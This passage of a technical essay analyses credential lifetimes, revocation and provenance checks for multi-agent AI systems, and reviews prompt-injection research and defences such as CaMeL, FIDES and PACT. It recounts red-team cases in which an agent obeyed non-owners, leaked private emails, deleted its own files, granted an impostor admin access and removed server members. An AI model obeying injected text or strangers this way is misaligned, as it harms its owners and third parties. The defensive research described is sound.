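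GitGuardian calculates that replacing a 90-day key with a 15-minute token cuts the maximum exposure by a factor of 8,640. That figure is correct only if nobody would have noticed the stolen key for 90 days. If someone would have noticed it after six hours, the factor is 24.

Withdrawing a credential doesn't always take effect immediately either. In tests described by Leon (2026) in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, the security company Aikido created a key, deleted it, and kept sending several requests a second until Google stopped accepting them. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* reports that deleted keys worked for a median of about 16 minutes over ten trials, although Google's website told users that deletion took effect immediately. Google first closed the report as "won't fix", then reopened it in May 2026 as an urgent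 bug.

A 5-minute token would have expired before most of those deletions took effect. Expiry has the advantage that each service can read the expiry time in the token without waiting for notice from another system. But withdrawal can be much faster in Google's newer systems. CyberInsider reports that newer keys for Gemini stopped working in about a minute, and keys for service accounts in about five seconds.

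### What an attacker can do before the token expires

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), summarised in Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), describes a case that Mandiant investigated in the second quarter of 2026. An attacker, apparently after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions to set up a group of agents there. The agents scanned for vulnerable systems, fixed technical problems and switched between network addresses without human help. The attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in under six hours, and it harvested thousands of credentials belonging to third parties.

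A company that took six hours to detect this campaign would have found it already finished. Whether short lifetimes would have protected the owners of the credentials depends on how soon the attacker used them. A 5-minute token is useless by the time a criminal sells it the next day, but it can still work if the criminal's software tries it immediately. Some criminals have such software. The server of stolen secrets that Google found in a separate case had a dashboard for checking them in real time.

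Criminals have also become faster at passing access to one another. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between one group breaking in and handing access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to."

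A person still started the six-hour campaign. In September Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, but by November it had. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) describes a group of agents that compared software before and after a security patch, worked out what the patch had fixed, and could attack systems that still had the flaw.

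Shorter lifetimes limit harm that builds up over time more than harm done by a single call. Rediff reports that thieves using stolen access to AI services have run up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. At a steady rate, that is about $25,000 in six hours but only $350 in five minutes, so a five-minute expiry would prevent most of the loss. It would have done much less for PocketOS, whose data disappeared after a single call. A one-day token that can only pay Alice's own account is arguably safer than a five-minute token that can pay anyone.

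Parakhin, who works at Okta, proposes limiting the number of calls instead of the time. After 50 calls, say, the agent has to request a new credential, and the issuer refuses if the company has revoked its access. Parakhin compared this with three other methods in a simulation where an agent makes 100 calls in each time step:

| What stops the agent | Calls made after revocation |
|---|---|
| The token expires after 60 steps | 6,000 |
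| A delayed check of the token's status | 2,400 |
| A revocation message that takes 5 steps to arrive | 500 |
| The token runs out after 50 calls | 50 |

These results mostly restate the assumptions, since 100 times 60 is 6,000 and a limit of 50 gives 50. No real service was involved. But the reasoning is sound, because a faster agent uses up its 50 calls sooner and doesn't get any more. The limit applies to each permission separately, so several agents in a chain could make more than 50 calls between them, and it doesn't prevent a harmful first call.

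### When the attacker can renew

The formula for $W$ assumes that the thief has copied one credential and can't get another. But an attacker who controls the payments agent can keep renewing its token, just as SPIRE would keep issuing certificates to a compromised process. Parakhin's limit has the same problem, because the issuer keeps granting another 50 calls until someone detects the attack.

A short lifetime still helps after detection. The company can tell its token service to stop renewing the agent's access, and the attacker's last token then expires within minutes even if no other service hears about the problem. The attacker's total time is

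$$W = D + \min(L, R),$$

where $L$ is now the time left on the newest token. With six-hour detection and 5-minute tokens, that is up to six hours and five minutes. This is much worse than the five minutes in the table, and nearly all of it is detection time.

A stolen refresh token, like those taken in the Drift case, restores the long window even if the thief doesn't control the agent. A common defence is rotation. Each time the agent uses its refresh token, the token service cancels it and sends a replacement. If a thief and the agent both hold the same token, whoever uses it second presents a cancelled one, and the token service can then cut off both. This works well for an agent that renews every five minutes, but badly for one that has finished its job, because the thief may be the only one who uses the token again. Rotation can also raise a false alarm if the network loses the reply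 containing the replacement, because the agent will try again with the old token. Binding the refresh token to a private key avoids these problems, provided the thief hasn't also taken the key.

GitGuardian also notes that some teams keep a long-lived key in reserve because renewal sometimes fails. An attacker who finds that key doesn't need the short-lived tokens and can misuse it for much longer. A company should therefore estimate its exposure from the lifetime of the longest-lived credential an attacker could reach from the agent, even if the agent normally uses a different one.

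### What frequent renewal costs

Suppose Alice's company has an agent check a year of old expense claims overnight, which takes ten hours. With 5-minute tokens, it needs about 120 renewals. If each one fails independently once in a thousand attempts, the chance of at least one failure during the night is

$$1 - 0.999^{120} \approx 11\%.$$

The chance is about 4% with 15-minute tokens and about 1% with one-hour tokens. A single retry would cut the 11% to roughly 0.01% if the retry also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, independent of the first attempt.

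Real failures are rarely so independent. If the token service is down, a retry a second later will fail too. An agent can prepare by renewing early. If it renews halfway through the token's lifetime, a 5-minute token gives it two and a half minutes to keep trying before it loses access, and a one-hour token gives it half an hour. The token's lifetime therefore limits how long an outage the agent can survive, and a company that wants 5-minute tokens needs a token service that almost never goes down for more than two and a half minutes.

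Caching reduces the number of requests. The agent can keep a token and reuse it for several calls, although GitGuardian advises that the cache should never outlast the task. Services often cache as well. If the payment service checks a token's validity with the token service and caches the result for ten minutes, it may accept the token for up to ten minutes after it is withdrawn. That delay adds to $R$ and can easily be longer than the token's lifetime.

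Clock differences also matter more as lifetimes shrink. If the payment service's clock runs two minutes ahead of the token service's, a 5-minute token stops working after three minutes. If the payment service's clock runs two minutes behind, the token works for seven minutes, or the service may reject it at first because its start time appears to be in the future. Services usually allow a little leeway for clock differences. One minute of leeway lengthens a 5-minute token by a fifth but makes no practical difference to a 24-hour token.

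GitGuardian suggests credential lifetimes of 5 to 15 minutes for an agent working with a user who is present, 15 to 60 minutes for routine background work, and one to six hours for some stages of a long task. It bases these ranges on general practice rather than measurements, but they seem reasonable starting points.

Long tasks may also continue after the user logs off. Alice may submit her claim at five o'clock and close her laptop. If the agents' tokens depend on her login session, they stop processing her claim when the session ends. If the orchestrator has a refresh token, it can keep acting for her all night, and perhaps for weeks after she has left the company. GitGuardian recommends splitting long jobs into stages with separate, narrow credentials. The token service could then check between stages whether Alice still works at the company.

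### Withdrawing authority during a task

Suppose security staff discover that an attacker has taken over Alice's account. Her company can block the account immediately, but an outside payment provider still has a valid token from her agent and no reason to doubt it. The OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, has published the Shared Signals Framework for such cases. The two companies set up a channel in advance, and Alice's company then sends a signed message through it saying that her session has ended. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines the message types.

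This could reduce withdrawal time to seconds, but only at services that have joined the channel. The provider also decides how to respond. It has to work out which of its tokens came from Alice's session, including those that agents obtained through several exchanges, which is difficult if the tokens don't record the chain.

Even when a token is successfully revoked, work it already authorized may continue. Suppose the payments agent has booked Alice's repayment for the midnight run. Her company then cancels the task, revokes the token and shuts down the agent, all successfully. The payment service still pays at midnight, because it accepted the booking hours earlier and doesn't check the token again. Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a similar case in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* and point out that both MCP and A2A treat cancellation as a request to stop, with no guarantee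 that the work has ended.

Their solution closes off the remaining work in four steps:

1. A central record retires the authority, so that nobody can issue new credentials under it.
2. Each service that could still act puts up a "fence" and refuses any later action that depends on that authority.
3. Each service reports what it accepted before the fence went up, and which requests it passed to others.
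4. A coordinator checks that every request one service sent matches one that another received.

The result is "quiescent" only if every item is accounted for. Otherwise it is "not quiescent" or "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as success. Zhu and Wang tested this in 17 cases without real providers, and all 17 gave the results they expected. Late actions got through when the tests used cancellation alone or retired the authority without a fence, but not when they retired the authority and used a fence. If a provider won't disclose its queue, the result remains indeterminate, and a fence cannot reverse a payment already sent.

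Cascading revocation withdraws a credential and everything derived from it. This is simple in a chain but harder when an agent works for more than one party. If the payments agent serves both the expense orchestrator and Bob's payroll orchestrator, shutting it down because of a problem with expenses would also stop payroll. If it keeps running, it might use its payroll authority to finish the suspect expense payment. Zhu and Wang let work continue only if the system explicitly switches it to another source of authority that is sufficient by itself. *VERA* (2026) argues that existing methods, including macaroons and SPIFFE, don't define exactly what an agent should lose when one of its sources of authority disappears.

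*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a different approach, in which credentials work only while the parent agent keeps sending proof that it is running. If the company stops the orchestrator, its sub-agents lose their access soon afterwards, and the company doesn't have to find them all. A network fault that blocks this proof would also stop the sub-agents of a healthy orchestrator, a drawback much like that of 5-minute tokens.

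### Whether agents can keep track of revoked authority

Cascading revocation needs an accurate record of who granted what to whom. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies whether language models can maintain and use such a record. In its main example, a company gives one agent permission to export data, and that agent passes it to a second, which schedules an export. The company then revokes the first agent's permission. The second agent must stop if its permission came only from the first, but it may continue if the company had also given it permission directly.

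Before the revocation, both versions have the same list of current permissions, so that list can't determine the right answer. Choi and colleagues prove that for $N$ agents and one permission, at least

$$2^{N(N-1)/2}$$

different situations can look identical in this way and still require different decisions later. With ten agents, that is about 35 trillion. Storage isn't the obstacle, because 45 bits are enough to distinguish that many situations. But a system that saves only current permissions has thrown away information it will need.

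The test used pairs of cases that looked alike before the revocation but had opposite correct answers. A model had to get both right to score, so one that always allowed the action would score zero. Four open-weight models first received an automatically produced summary of up to 256 tokens. Three got none of the 16 pairs right, and the fourth got two. When the models also received a correct decision from a trusted source, three got all 16 pairs right and one got 15.

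This reflects less badly on the models than it seems to, because in a related test with GPT-5.6, the summaries for both halves of each pair were identical, so no model could have told them apart. GPT-5.6 got none of 32 pairs right from the summaries but got 30 right from the full history. The trusted decision simply supplied the answer.

A second experiment is more informative about long-running agents. Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 had to keep their own record of permissions, up to 1,024 tokens long, while events arrived in eight batches. At each step they saw only their previous record and the new events. They then had to decide whether an action was still allowed after one more revocation:

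| Information available | Qwen3.6, correct pairs of 96 | Gemma 4, correct pairs of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own record | 57 | 61 |
| The full history | 90 | 86 |
| An exact ledger of permissions | 94 | 88 |

The exact ledger always fitted within the same limit, so the models had enough space for a correct record. Part of the difficulty was in using the record. In the cases about expired permissions, Gemma's records passed the researchers' checks in 30 of 32 pairs, but it answered only 15 of those 30 correctly. The comparison with the exact ledger isn't perfectly fair, because the prompts described the ledger as complete and warned that the model's own record might have gaps. This could have made the models more hesitant when using their own records.

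The researchers also tested what happens when a model gets the decision wrong. Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in 128 cases where its decisions took effect directly, and all eight went through. In another 128 cases, an enforcement point checked each action against a trusted ledger and blocked all eight of Qwen's unauthorised attempts. The check didn't improve Qwen's judgement, since Qwen got no complete pairs right in either set. The test also used an up-to-date ledger, whereas a real payment service's copy would be wrong until news of the revocation arrived.

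## Can credentials or lineage stop an agent that has been misled?

Even with a perfect ledger, an enforcement point blocks only actions that an agent has no authority to take. A misled agent can also do harm with authority it has, and none of the five remedies was designed to prevent that.

Suppose Alice's company lets its expense assistant pay hotels directly. An attacker emails a forged invoice for £640. The invoice copies a real one from a hotel where Alice has just stayed for the first time, but directs payment to account 2291. The receipts agent extracts the details and the payments agent pays the invoice. The payments agent's certificate is genuine. Its token is two minutes old, names Alice and both agents, and permits one supplier payment of up to £1,000. The broker checks the amount and makes the payment call, and every party signs its handoffs. The investigator later has a complete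 and accurate record of what happened, but none of these measures prevented the theft.

Alice's own account number is in her personnel file, but the company has no such record for a new hotel, and even established suppliers sometimes change banks.

### What a narrow token leaves open

The usual reply is that narrow authority limits the loss. The attacker got £640 and couldn't have got more than £1,000 from that token, whereas a shared key might have exposed the whole account. Attackers can keep trying, so a company that expects some attacks to succeed has good reason to limit how much each one can take. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, on coding tasks. Injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with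 a hundred.

Repeated payments also weaken the reply, because a limit on each payment doesn't limit their total. Forty forged invoices at £950 each come to £38,000, and every payment is within scope. A daily cap would stop this, as long as the payment service keeps one count for all the agents.

An agent's access to information is harder to cap than its spending. Surapani and colleagues describe an assistant allowed to read a calendar, a location history, emails and contacts. Each read is permitted, but together they can reveal a relationship that no single source disclosed. Decades ago, database researchers similarly found that a series of harmless-looking statistical queries could expose one person's record. Their remedies, such as adding noise to the answers, don't transfer easily to an agent that combines several tools by reasoning in ordinary language.

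Ordinary scopes also leave out purposes. For example, `files.read` doesn't specify who may see the results, or that the permission should end when the task does. Surapani and colleagues suggest an "authorization envelope" for each task, which would list the permitted operations, objects, recipients, time window and depth of delegation. But users give agents instructions like "triage these tickets", which don't specify those limits, so somebody has to write the envelope. If the model writes it, the model sets its own limits, and an attacker who misleads it may get a wider envelope. The company could instead use approved templates for common tasks, which are less flexible, or ask the user to confirm each envelope, which takes effort.

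Even a well-written envelope, such as "Pay the hotel for Alice's stay," wouldn't have stopped the agent from paying the forged invoice, because the agent believed it was paying the hotel for her stay.

### Checking authority and content together

Surapani and colleagues propose checking each tool call against two graphs at once. The delegation graph shows what authority is available, and the provenance graph shows whether the content behind the request is allowed to invoke that authority.

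In one example, a user asks a calendar agent to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The software labels the invitation untrusted when it enters the agent's context. The agent then tries to look up the salary and send the email. An enforcement point refuses both calls without having to recognise the text as malicious, because the user delegated only the right to read a calendar and because the requests came from untrusted text.

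The delegation test alone would have blocked both calls in the example, which makes it an easier case than it looks. But in the forged-invoice case, the payments agent does have authority to pay hotels, so only the provenance test gives a reason to refuse. The account number came from an attachment anyone could have sent.

The result also depends on where the enforcement point is. A gateway in front of the email service receives a valid token and an outside recipient. Without more information, it must either refuse every outside email or let this one through. A guard inside the orchestrator can detect that the request came from the invitation, but a sub-agent that calls the email tool directly will bypass it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several enforcement points.

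They name two main gaps. Several research systems check calls before they run, but no standard ensures that every call in every framework goes through such a check. The other gap is aggregation. They rated ten families of mechanism against seven requirements, and limits on cumulative use of information were the only requirement that no family met more than partly. (They rated only the work they had reviewed, so an unpublished system could do better.)

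They also warn that labels may not stay attached when a model summarises a document or stores it in memory, which would undermine the provenance test. If an agent saves a line from the forged invoice as a note about the hotel, in a later session it may treat the account number as something the company already knew.

### How CaMeL and FIDES track untrusted values

In CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, a model turns the user's request into a program before any untrusted text can influence it. A separate model reads the untrusted content. A special interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and permitted readers. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the program uses a restricted form of Python, and CaMeL checks each tool call against the origin of its data.

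Text in an invoice therefore can't add a step to the plan. But if the plan already includes "pay the account on the invoice", the attacker still supplies the account, and the company depends on the check of the account's tag.

FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the model plan as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data a label, trusted or untrusted. Anything computed from several inputs gets the combined label

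$$\ell = \ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n,$$

which is "trusted" only if every input is trusted. The forged invoice would go through FIDES like this:

1. A tool reads the invoice and labels its text untrusted.
2. FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to extract the account and the total. Both answers go into new variables, also labelled untrusted.
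4. The planning model proposes a payment using those variables. FIDES fills in the values and compares their labels with the company's policy.

A policy could accept an untrusted total but require a trusted payee. FIDES would then block the payment to account 2291, but it would also block a payment to a genuine new hotel's account for the same reason.

Sometimes the planning model has to learn something from untrusted text before it can choose the next step. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, so an attacker controls only one bit. That leaves little room for an injected instruction, but one bit may be enough for an attack to succeed if the question is "Should we pay this?"

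Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the set of tasks with hidden instructions that AgentCap's developers also used. An ordinary agent using GPT-4o fell for 152 injections. FIDES without its policy checks fell for 21, and with them for none. The price was a large loss of completed tasks, measured here without any attack:

| Tasks completed | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
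| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, same checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES did better than an ordinary agent with the same checks added, except on travel tasks, and its results improved with a stronger model. But its score on banking tasks fell from almost 99% to about half, and much of that loss was by design. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, as an agent that pays invoices also does.

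The perfect security score also needs a caveat, because the researchers labelled a field untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. The labels therefore covered every place where an attack would appear, whereas a company has to guess where attacks will appear.

CaMeL seems to reduce performance less. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. None of the kinds of injection it was designed to stop succeeded. Those results come from o3, a stronger model than GPT-4o, and the reduction seems to depend heavily on the model. In a 2026 comparison using weaker models, CaMeL completed only about 30% of tasks.

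### Provenance for individual arguments

That comparison comes from Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*. They argue that earlier defences check a tool call as a whole when they should check each argument. If a user asks an agent to summarise a website and email the summary to the boss, the website should determine the body of the email but not the recipient.

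Their system, PACT, gives each argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content, and sets a minimum level of trust for it. A value $v_i$ passes only if

$$\tau(v_i) \ge \tau_i^{\min} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{O}(v_i) \cap F_i = \emptyset,$$

where $\tau$ is its trust level, $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of sources that contributed to it and $F_i$ is the set of sources forbidden for that argument. An account number is a target, so one taken from an emailed invoice would fail. PACT can make an exception if a trusted procedure vouches for the value in that role. Alice's company could use this to accept a new hotel's account after someone had phoned the hotel on a number from another source.

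PACT's criticism of earlier work is overstated. FIDES already labels arguments separately, and Costa and colleagues use almost the same example as PACT, with a trusted recipient and an untrusted message. PACT's clearer contribution is a standard set of roles. When Fan and colleagues replaced the roles with one strict threshold for every argument, AgentDojo task completion in that test fell from 18.6% to 14.4%.

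On the three strongest models they tested, PACT blocked every attack and completed more tasks than CaMeL:

| Model | Attacks blocked with no defence | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, CaMeL | Tasks, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24 of 27 | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26 of 27 | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| Qwen-max | 26 of 27 | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |

The first column shows that these models resisted nearly every attack with no defence, so PACT's perfect security score reflects only one to three more blocked attacks per model and is weak evidence that PACT improves security. The evidence that it completes more tasks than CaMeL is stronger.

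PACT also depends on correct labels. It identified an argument's role correctly 87.1% of the time on 20 real MCP tools, and a value's source only 77.4% of the time. It doesn't cover false content in a permitted field, so a forged total could still get through if the company treated the amount as content.

Other 2026 systems follow values across several steps. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) traces each argument back through earlier tool calls and counts the consecutive untrusted retrievals that fed into it. It treats two or more as a sign that an injection has passed through intermediate results that hide its origin. *PACE* (2026) comes close to the combined test that Surapani and colleagues want by comparing the proposed action with the authenticated request and the recorded sources just before a call takes effect.

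*SPA* (2026) shows that stopping the last few attacks can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Its agent commits to a plan first, and in the most useful setting only four of 949 attack runs succeeded without label checks. Adding the checks stopped those four but cut the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%. All four successful attacks came from a single banking task, number 12 in AgentDojo's list. It is one of the tasks that FIDES blocks, which prevents the attacks but also leaves the task undone.

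*APPA* (2026) tries to recover some of the lost usefulness by helping the agent find another route after a refused call. On one of its tests, removing these recovery plans reduced task completion to 35%, and no attacks succeeded with or without them. The paper leaves out AgentDojo because frontier models now resist the standard injections without any defence.

Fixed attacks are also a poor test because attackers can adapt to a defence. Narisetty and colleagues point out that twelve earlier defences, which tried to make models recognise or ignore malicious text, looked strong until attackers adapted to them. Most then failed more than 90% of the time. Checks outside the model may hold up better. In the researchers' own trial with a small open model, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They tried only one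 adapted attack, and call the result consistent with their hypothesis but not proof of it.

### Instructions from strangers and other agents

All these systems assume that the user's own request is trustworthy. But an agent with an email address and a chat account gets requests from many people and has to work out which of them it serves.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. The paper presents case studies and doesn't estimate how often each failure happens.

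The agents did most of what non-owners asked, as long as the request didn't look harmful. One researcher invented an urgent problem and got an agent, Ash, to hand over a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with the researcher. Another agent refused a direct request for the social security number contained in an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it, including the number and the bank details.

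A researcher also impersonated Ash's owner by changing their display name to match the owner's. Ash noticed in the original channel, where it could see that the account's permanent ID hadn't changed. But in a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and gave the impostor administrative access.

Identity controls would have helped in these cases. If Ash's software had checked the permanent ID before any privileged action, changing the name would not have worked. If the mail tool had applied the permissions of the person asking, a stranger would not have had access to the owner's inbox.

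Credentials and lineage would have helped much less in another case. A non-owner persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to it in its memory file. The document stayed editable, and the non-owner later added "holidays" with instructions for each. Ash followed them. It tried to get other agents to shut down, and when the non-owner added a list of banned members, it removed people from the server. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

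Ash used its own account and its own permissions. If it had signed its messages, the other agents could have confirmed that the link came from Ash, but the signatures would not have shown that a stranger controlled the linked text. A signed summary from the receipts agent has the same weakness. Narisetty and colleagues therefore treat other agents' output and stored memory as untrusted. Following this advice will protect a company better but also block more ordinary work, because agents in a chain mostly act on what other agents send them.

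The agents could sometimes protect themselves. Ash's colleagues Doug and Mira rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. But they checked the story by messaging the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the story had been true. In a separate case, Doug warned Mira that a researcher was probing them both, and Mira became more careful.

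### What would count as evidence

Identity controls should reduce some losses from injection attacks but not others. Actions outside an agent's scope should fail more often, and each successful attack should do less damage. The number of successful attacks within scope, like the forged invoice, should hardly change. A study of deployed systems could test all three predictions.

A convincing study would randomly assign similar jobs to agents that use the same model but different controls. One group would share a static key, a second would have separate identities and narrow tokens, and a third would add provenance checks that track content to the second group's controls. Comparing the first two groups would measure the combined effect of identity and scope, and comparing the second and third would measure the effect of provenance checks. The study would have to report money lost or records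 exposed, and legitimate work refused. Surapani and colleagues complain that researchers almost always leave out false refusals, although a system that blocks everything gets a perfect security score.

Testing the controls against real attacks alone would take a lot of data. If injections succeeded in one job in 10,000 and the controls halved that rate, each group in the comparison would need about 470,000 jobs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Tests with planted attacks would need far fewer jobs, especially if the testers could adapt the attacks to each set of controls.

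Existing tests address parts of this question. *Bounded Agents* (2026) builds delegation limits into AgentDojo and tests them with a compromised model across 609 pairs of user task and attack. This separates the effect of the limits from the model's own resistance, but the workplaces are simulated. Fan and colleagues ran PACT for seven days on 280 tool calls. It blocked all 13 attacks they observed and none of the 267 legitimate calls. With so few attacks, a defence that misses one in five would still stop all 13 about 5% of the time. The trial also had no comparison group, and it tested provenance checks, so it can't show what separate identities or narrower tokens would have achieved.

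## What adoption costs: old services, other organisations, privacy and approvals

In the published tests, checking tokens and signing handoffs took milliseconds, while a model often takes seconds to answer. But the researchers controlled nearly all the software in those tests, whereas Alice's company relies on software it doesn't control. Its payment provider may accept only an API key, and a partner's agents may keep no records.

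### Services that accept only a key

For services that can't read a modern credential, Kasselman and colleagues suggest token exchange or workload identity federation. The agent proves its identity with its usual certificate or token, then exchanges that proof for a second credential that the old service accepts. Neither method can create an API key, which only the payment provider can do, so the company needs a bridge that stores the key and decides who may use it. Carleton's draft leaves static credentials out of scope. For Alice's claim, the bridge would check the payments agent's certificate and the token that names Alice, and log both names. It would then either give the agent the key or make the payment itself, as a broker does. The second option is better, because giving the agent the key would bring back the original problem with static keys.

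Either way, the provider sees only the company's key, so it can't apply Alice's limits or block one suspicious agent while serving the others. An investigator has to match the provider's log to the bridge's, and two payments of £412 in the same second could be hard to tell apart.

If the provider lets callers attach a reference to each payment, the bridge can easily make the two logs match exactly. It puts a random number in the reference and stores the same number next to Alice's name. The provider learns nothing about Alice from the number, but it also can't confirm that she had anything to do with the payment, because it has only stored a string.

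Consumer websites are harder still. Fisher and Galluzzo write in NIST's *Back to the Future* that people commonly give their own passwords to agents, and that a business may then struggle to distinguish the agent from the customer. There is no bridge between the agent and the website, so there may be no second log either. The FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but that work is at an early stage.

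### Agents from another company

Suppose an outside firm runs the payments agent, and the payment provider has never dealt with that firm. A grant like Carleton's, signed by the platform that hosts the agent, can establish the agent's identity. The provider decides what the agent may do by attaching permissions to the agent's groups and roles. Carleton requires a separate set of these rules for each issuer, since two companies may both have a group called "finance" and mean different things by it. According to the draft, "deny semantics do not travel", which seems to mean that a ban at one company has no effect at another. To stop an agent from making payments through the provider, the outside firm therefore has to remove the property that gave the agent that permission or stop vouching for the agent.

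Each request therefore has to satisfy both companies' policies. This division is sensible because neither company would let the other write its rules, but it slows investigations. To find out why the provider allowed a payment, an investigator needs both policies as they stood that day, and the companies may store them in different formats.

Organisations also have to tell each other about changes to their agents. Lombardo describes a new draft, Workload Identity Security Events, which extends the Shared Signals Framework from people's accounts to running programs. A company could use it to tell its partners that it had replaced an agent's credential or stopped trusting the agent. The draft might also supply the retirement notice that Carleton's design lacks.

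A partner that keeps no records causes a different problem. Suppose Alice's company has a signed record of asking the outside firm to pay £412 to her account, but the provider's log shows the money going to account 2291. The investigator can tell that the account number changed inside the firm, but without the firm's log can't tell whether a doctored bill misled the agent or an employee edited the payment. If two consecutive firms kept no logs, the investigator couldn't tell which of them changed the number.

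A company can't always make its partners keep logs, but it can keep signed copies of everything it exchanges with them. If something goes wrong, those copies narrow the investigation to what happened between one exchange and the next.

Such gaps may be common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents. For 12 of them, it found no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. For many of the business products, it was unclear whether monitoring of individual runs existed. A product may still keep logs that its public documentation doesn't mention, but a customer would have to ask the vendor.

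### What the chain tells everyone who reads it

A complete delegation chain helps investigators, but it also discloses information to anyone else who receives it. The payment provider would learn who Alice is and which of her employer's agents handled her claim. After a few thousand claims, it could work out who travels most and how the company has organised its agents.

Carleton's sample grant shows how easily this happens. It identifies the agent by an opaque string, so a service can't learn anything from the identifier, but it also includes the agent's display name, group, role and chat channel.

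Kasselman and colleagues require that a user's identity not reach unrelated services, and that exchanges between companies disclose only what the other side needs for its decision. Where possible, they prefer opaque tokens, which are meaningless strings that a service sends to the token service for interpretation. The token service can then give each service a different amount of detail. This requires an extra call, which also reveals to the token service where Alice's agents are working.

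Pairwise identifiers hide her name without that call. The token service gives Alice a different pseudonym at each service, for example by hashing her account name with the service's name and a secret:

$$p = H(\text{service},\ \text{user},\ \text{secret}).$$

The payment provider sees the same pseudonym for Alice every month and can apply a monthly limit to it. A hotel booking service sees a different one, so the two can't combine their records by comparing names. Alice's employer knows the secret that links the pseudonyms to her and can identify her when it investigates. Pseudonyms give little protection if the payment itself contains her name and bank account, as a repayment must. The agents' names also remain visible unless her employer disguises them too.

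Redacting details from a signed record breaks its signature. In Dalugoda's HDP, removing the user's identity invalidates the root signature, so anyone who removes it must mark the copy as audit-only and never submit it for signature checks.

The mark is necessary because a failed signature check doesn't show whether a privacy filter removed Alice's name or an attacker removed it to hide whose request it was. If a company's services accept such failures on the assumption that a filter caused them, they will also accept the attacker's altered request. An unsigned "redacted" label wouldn't help, since the attacker could write that too. The party that removes the name should sign a statement that it did so, and the reader then has to decide whether to trust that party.

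(HDP has a further trap. In the March design, the signatures on later handoffs cover the root signature but not Alice's name directly. They would still pass after someone removed her name, so software that checked only those would accept a chain with no proven beginning.)

Selective disclosure prepares for omissions before anyone signs. The issuer combines each field with a random value, called a salt, and signs only the hashes:

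$$h_i = H(\text{salt}_i,\ \text{field}_i,\ \text{value}_i).$$

The record's holder gives the recipient the values and salts it needs. The recipient recomputes the salted hashes of those values and can verify the signature without seeing the other fields. If the hashes were unsalted, the payment provider could uncover a hidden name by hashing every name in the staff directory until one matched. The IETF's standard format for this kind of selective disclosure is SD-JWT.

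The drawback is that the holder chooses what to reveal, so a compromised orchestrator could hide the step in which an agent read outside email. A service whose decision depends on that step has to refuse records that omit it. For Alice's claim, a pairwise identifier for her and selective disclosure for the agents would probably work best. Redaction is better limited to copies that nobody will need to verify.

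A company that hides details from services still has to decide how long to keep them itself. Dalugoda points out that these tokens may count as personal data under European law, which calls for limits on retention. An investigator would rather keep everything, because a theft may be discovered months later.

### Approval before a task and during it

When Alice submits her claim, no agent has read the receipts yet, so she can approve repayment in general but not a payment of £412 to a particular account. If the system asks her again just before the payment, she can see the amount and the account, and her answer is much better evidence of what she wanted.

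Kasselman and colleagues require the token service to turn the user's confirmation into a grant that the payment service can verify. If the only check were a question in the agent's chat window, a misled agent could falsely report that she had clicked "yes".

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard, does part of this. The agent asks the token service to get Alice's approval, and the service sends a notification to her phone, where she approves or refuses. The agent never handles her password. But the agent has to start the process, and the payments agent may not know that the provider requires approval for new accounts until it tries to pay one. Lombardo therefore considers CIBA a poor fit for approval partway through a task.

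Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, let the service start the process instead. For Alice's claim:

1. The payments agent asks the payment service to pay £412 to account 2291, using its existing token.
2. The payment service decides that this payment needs approval. It returns a signed challenge that describes the payment.
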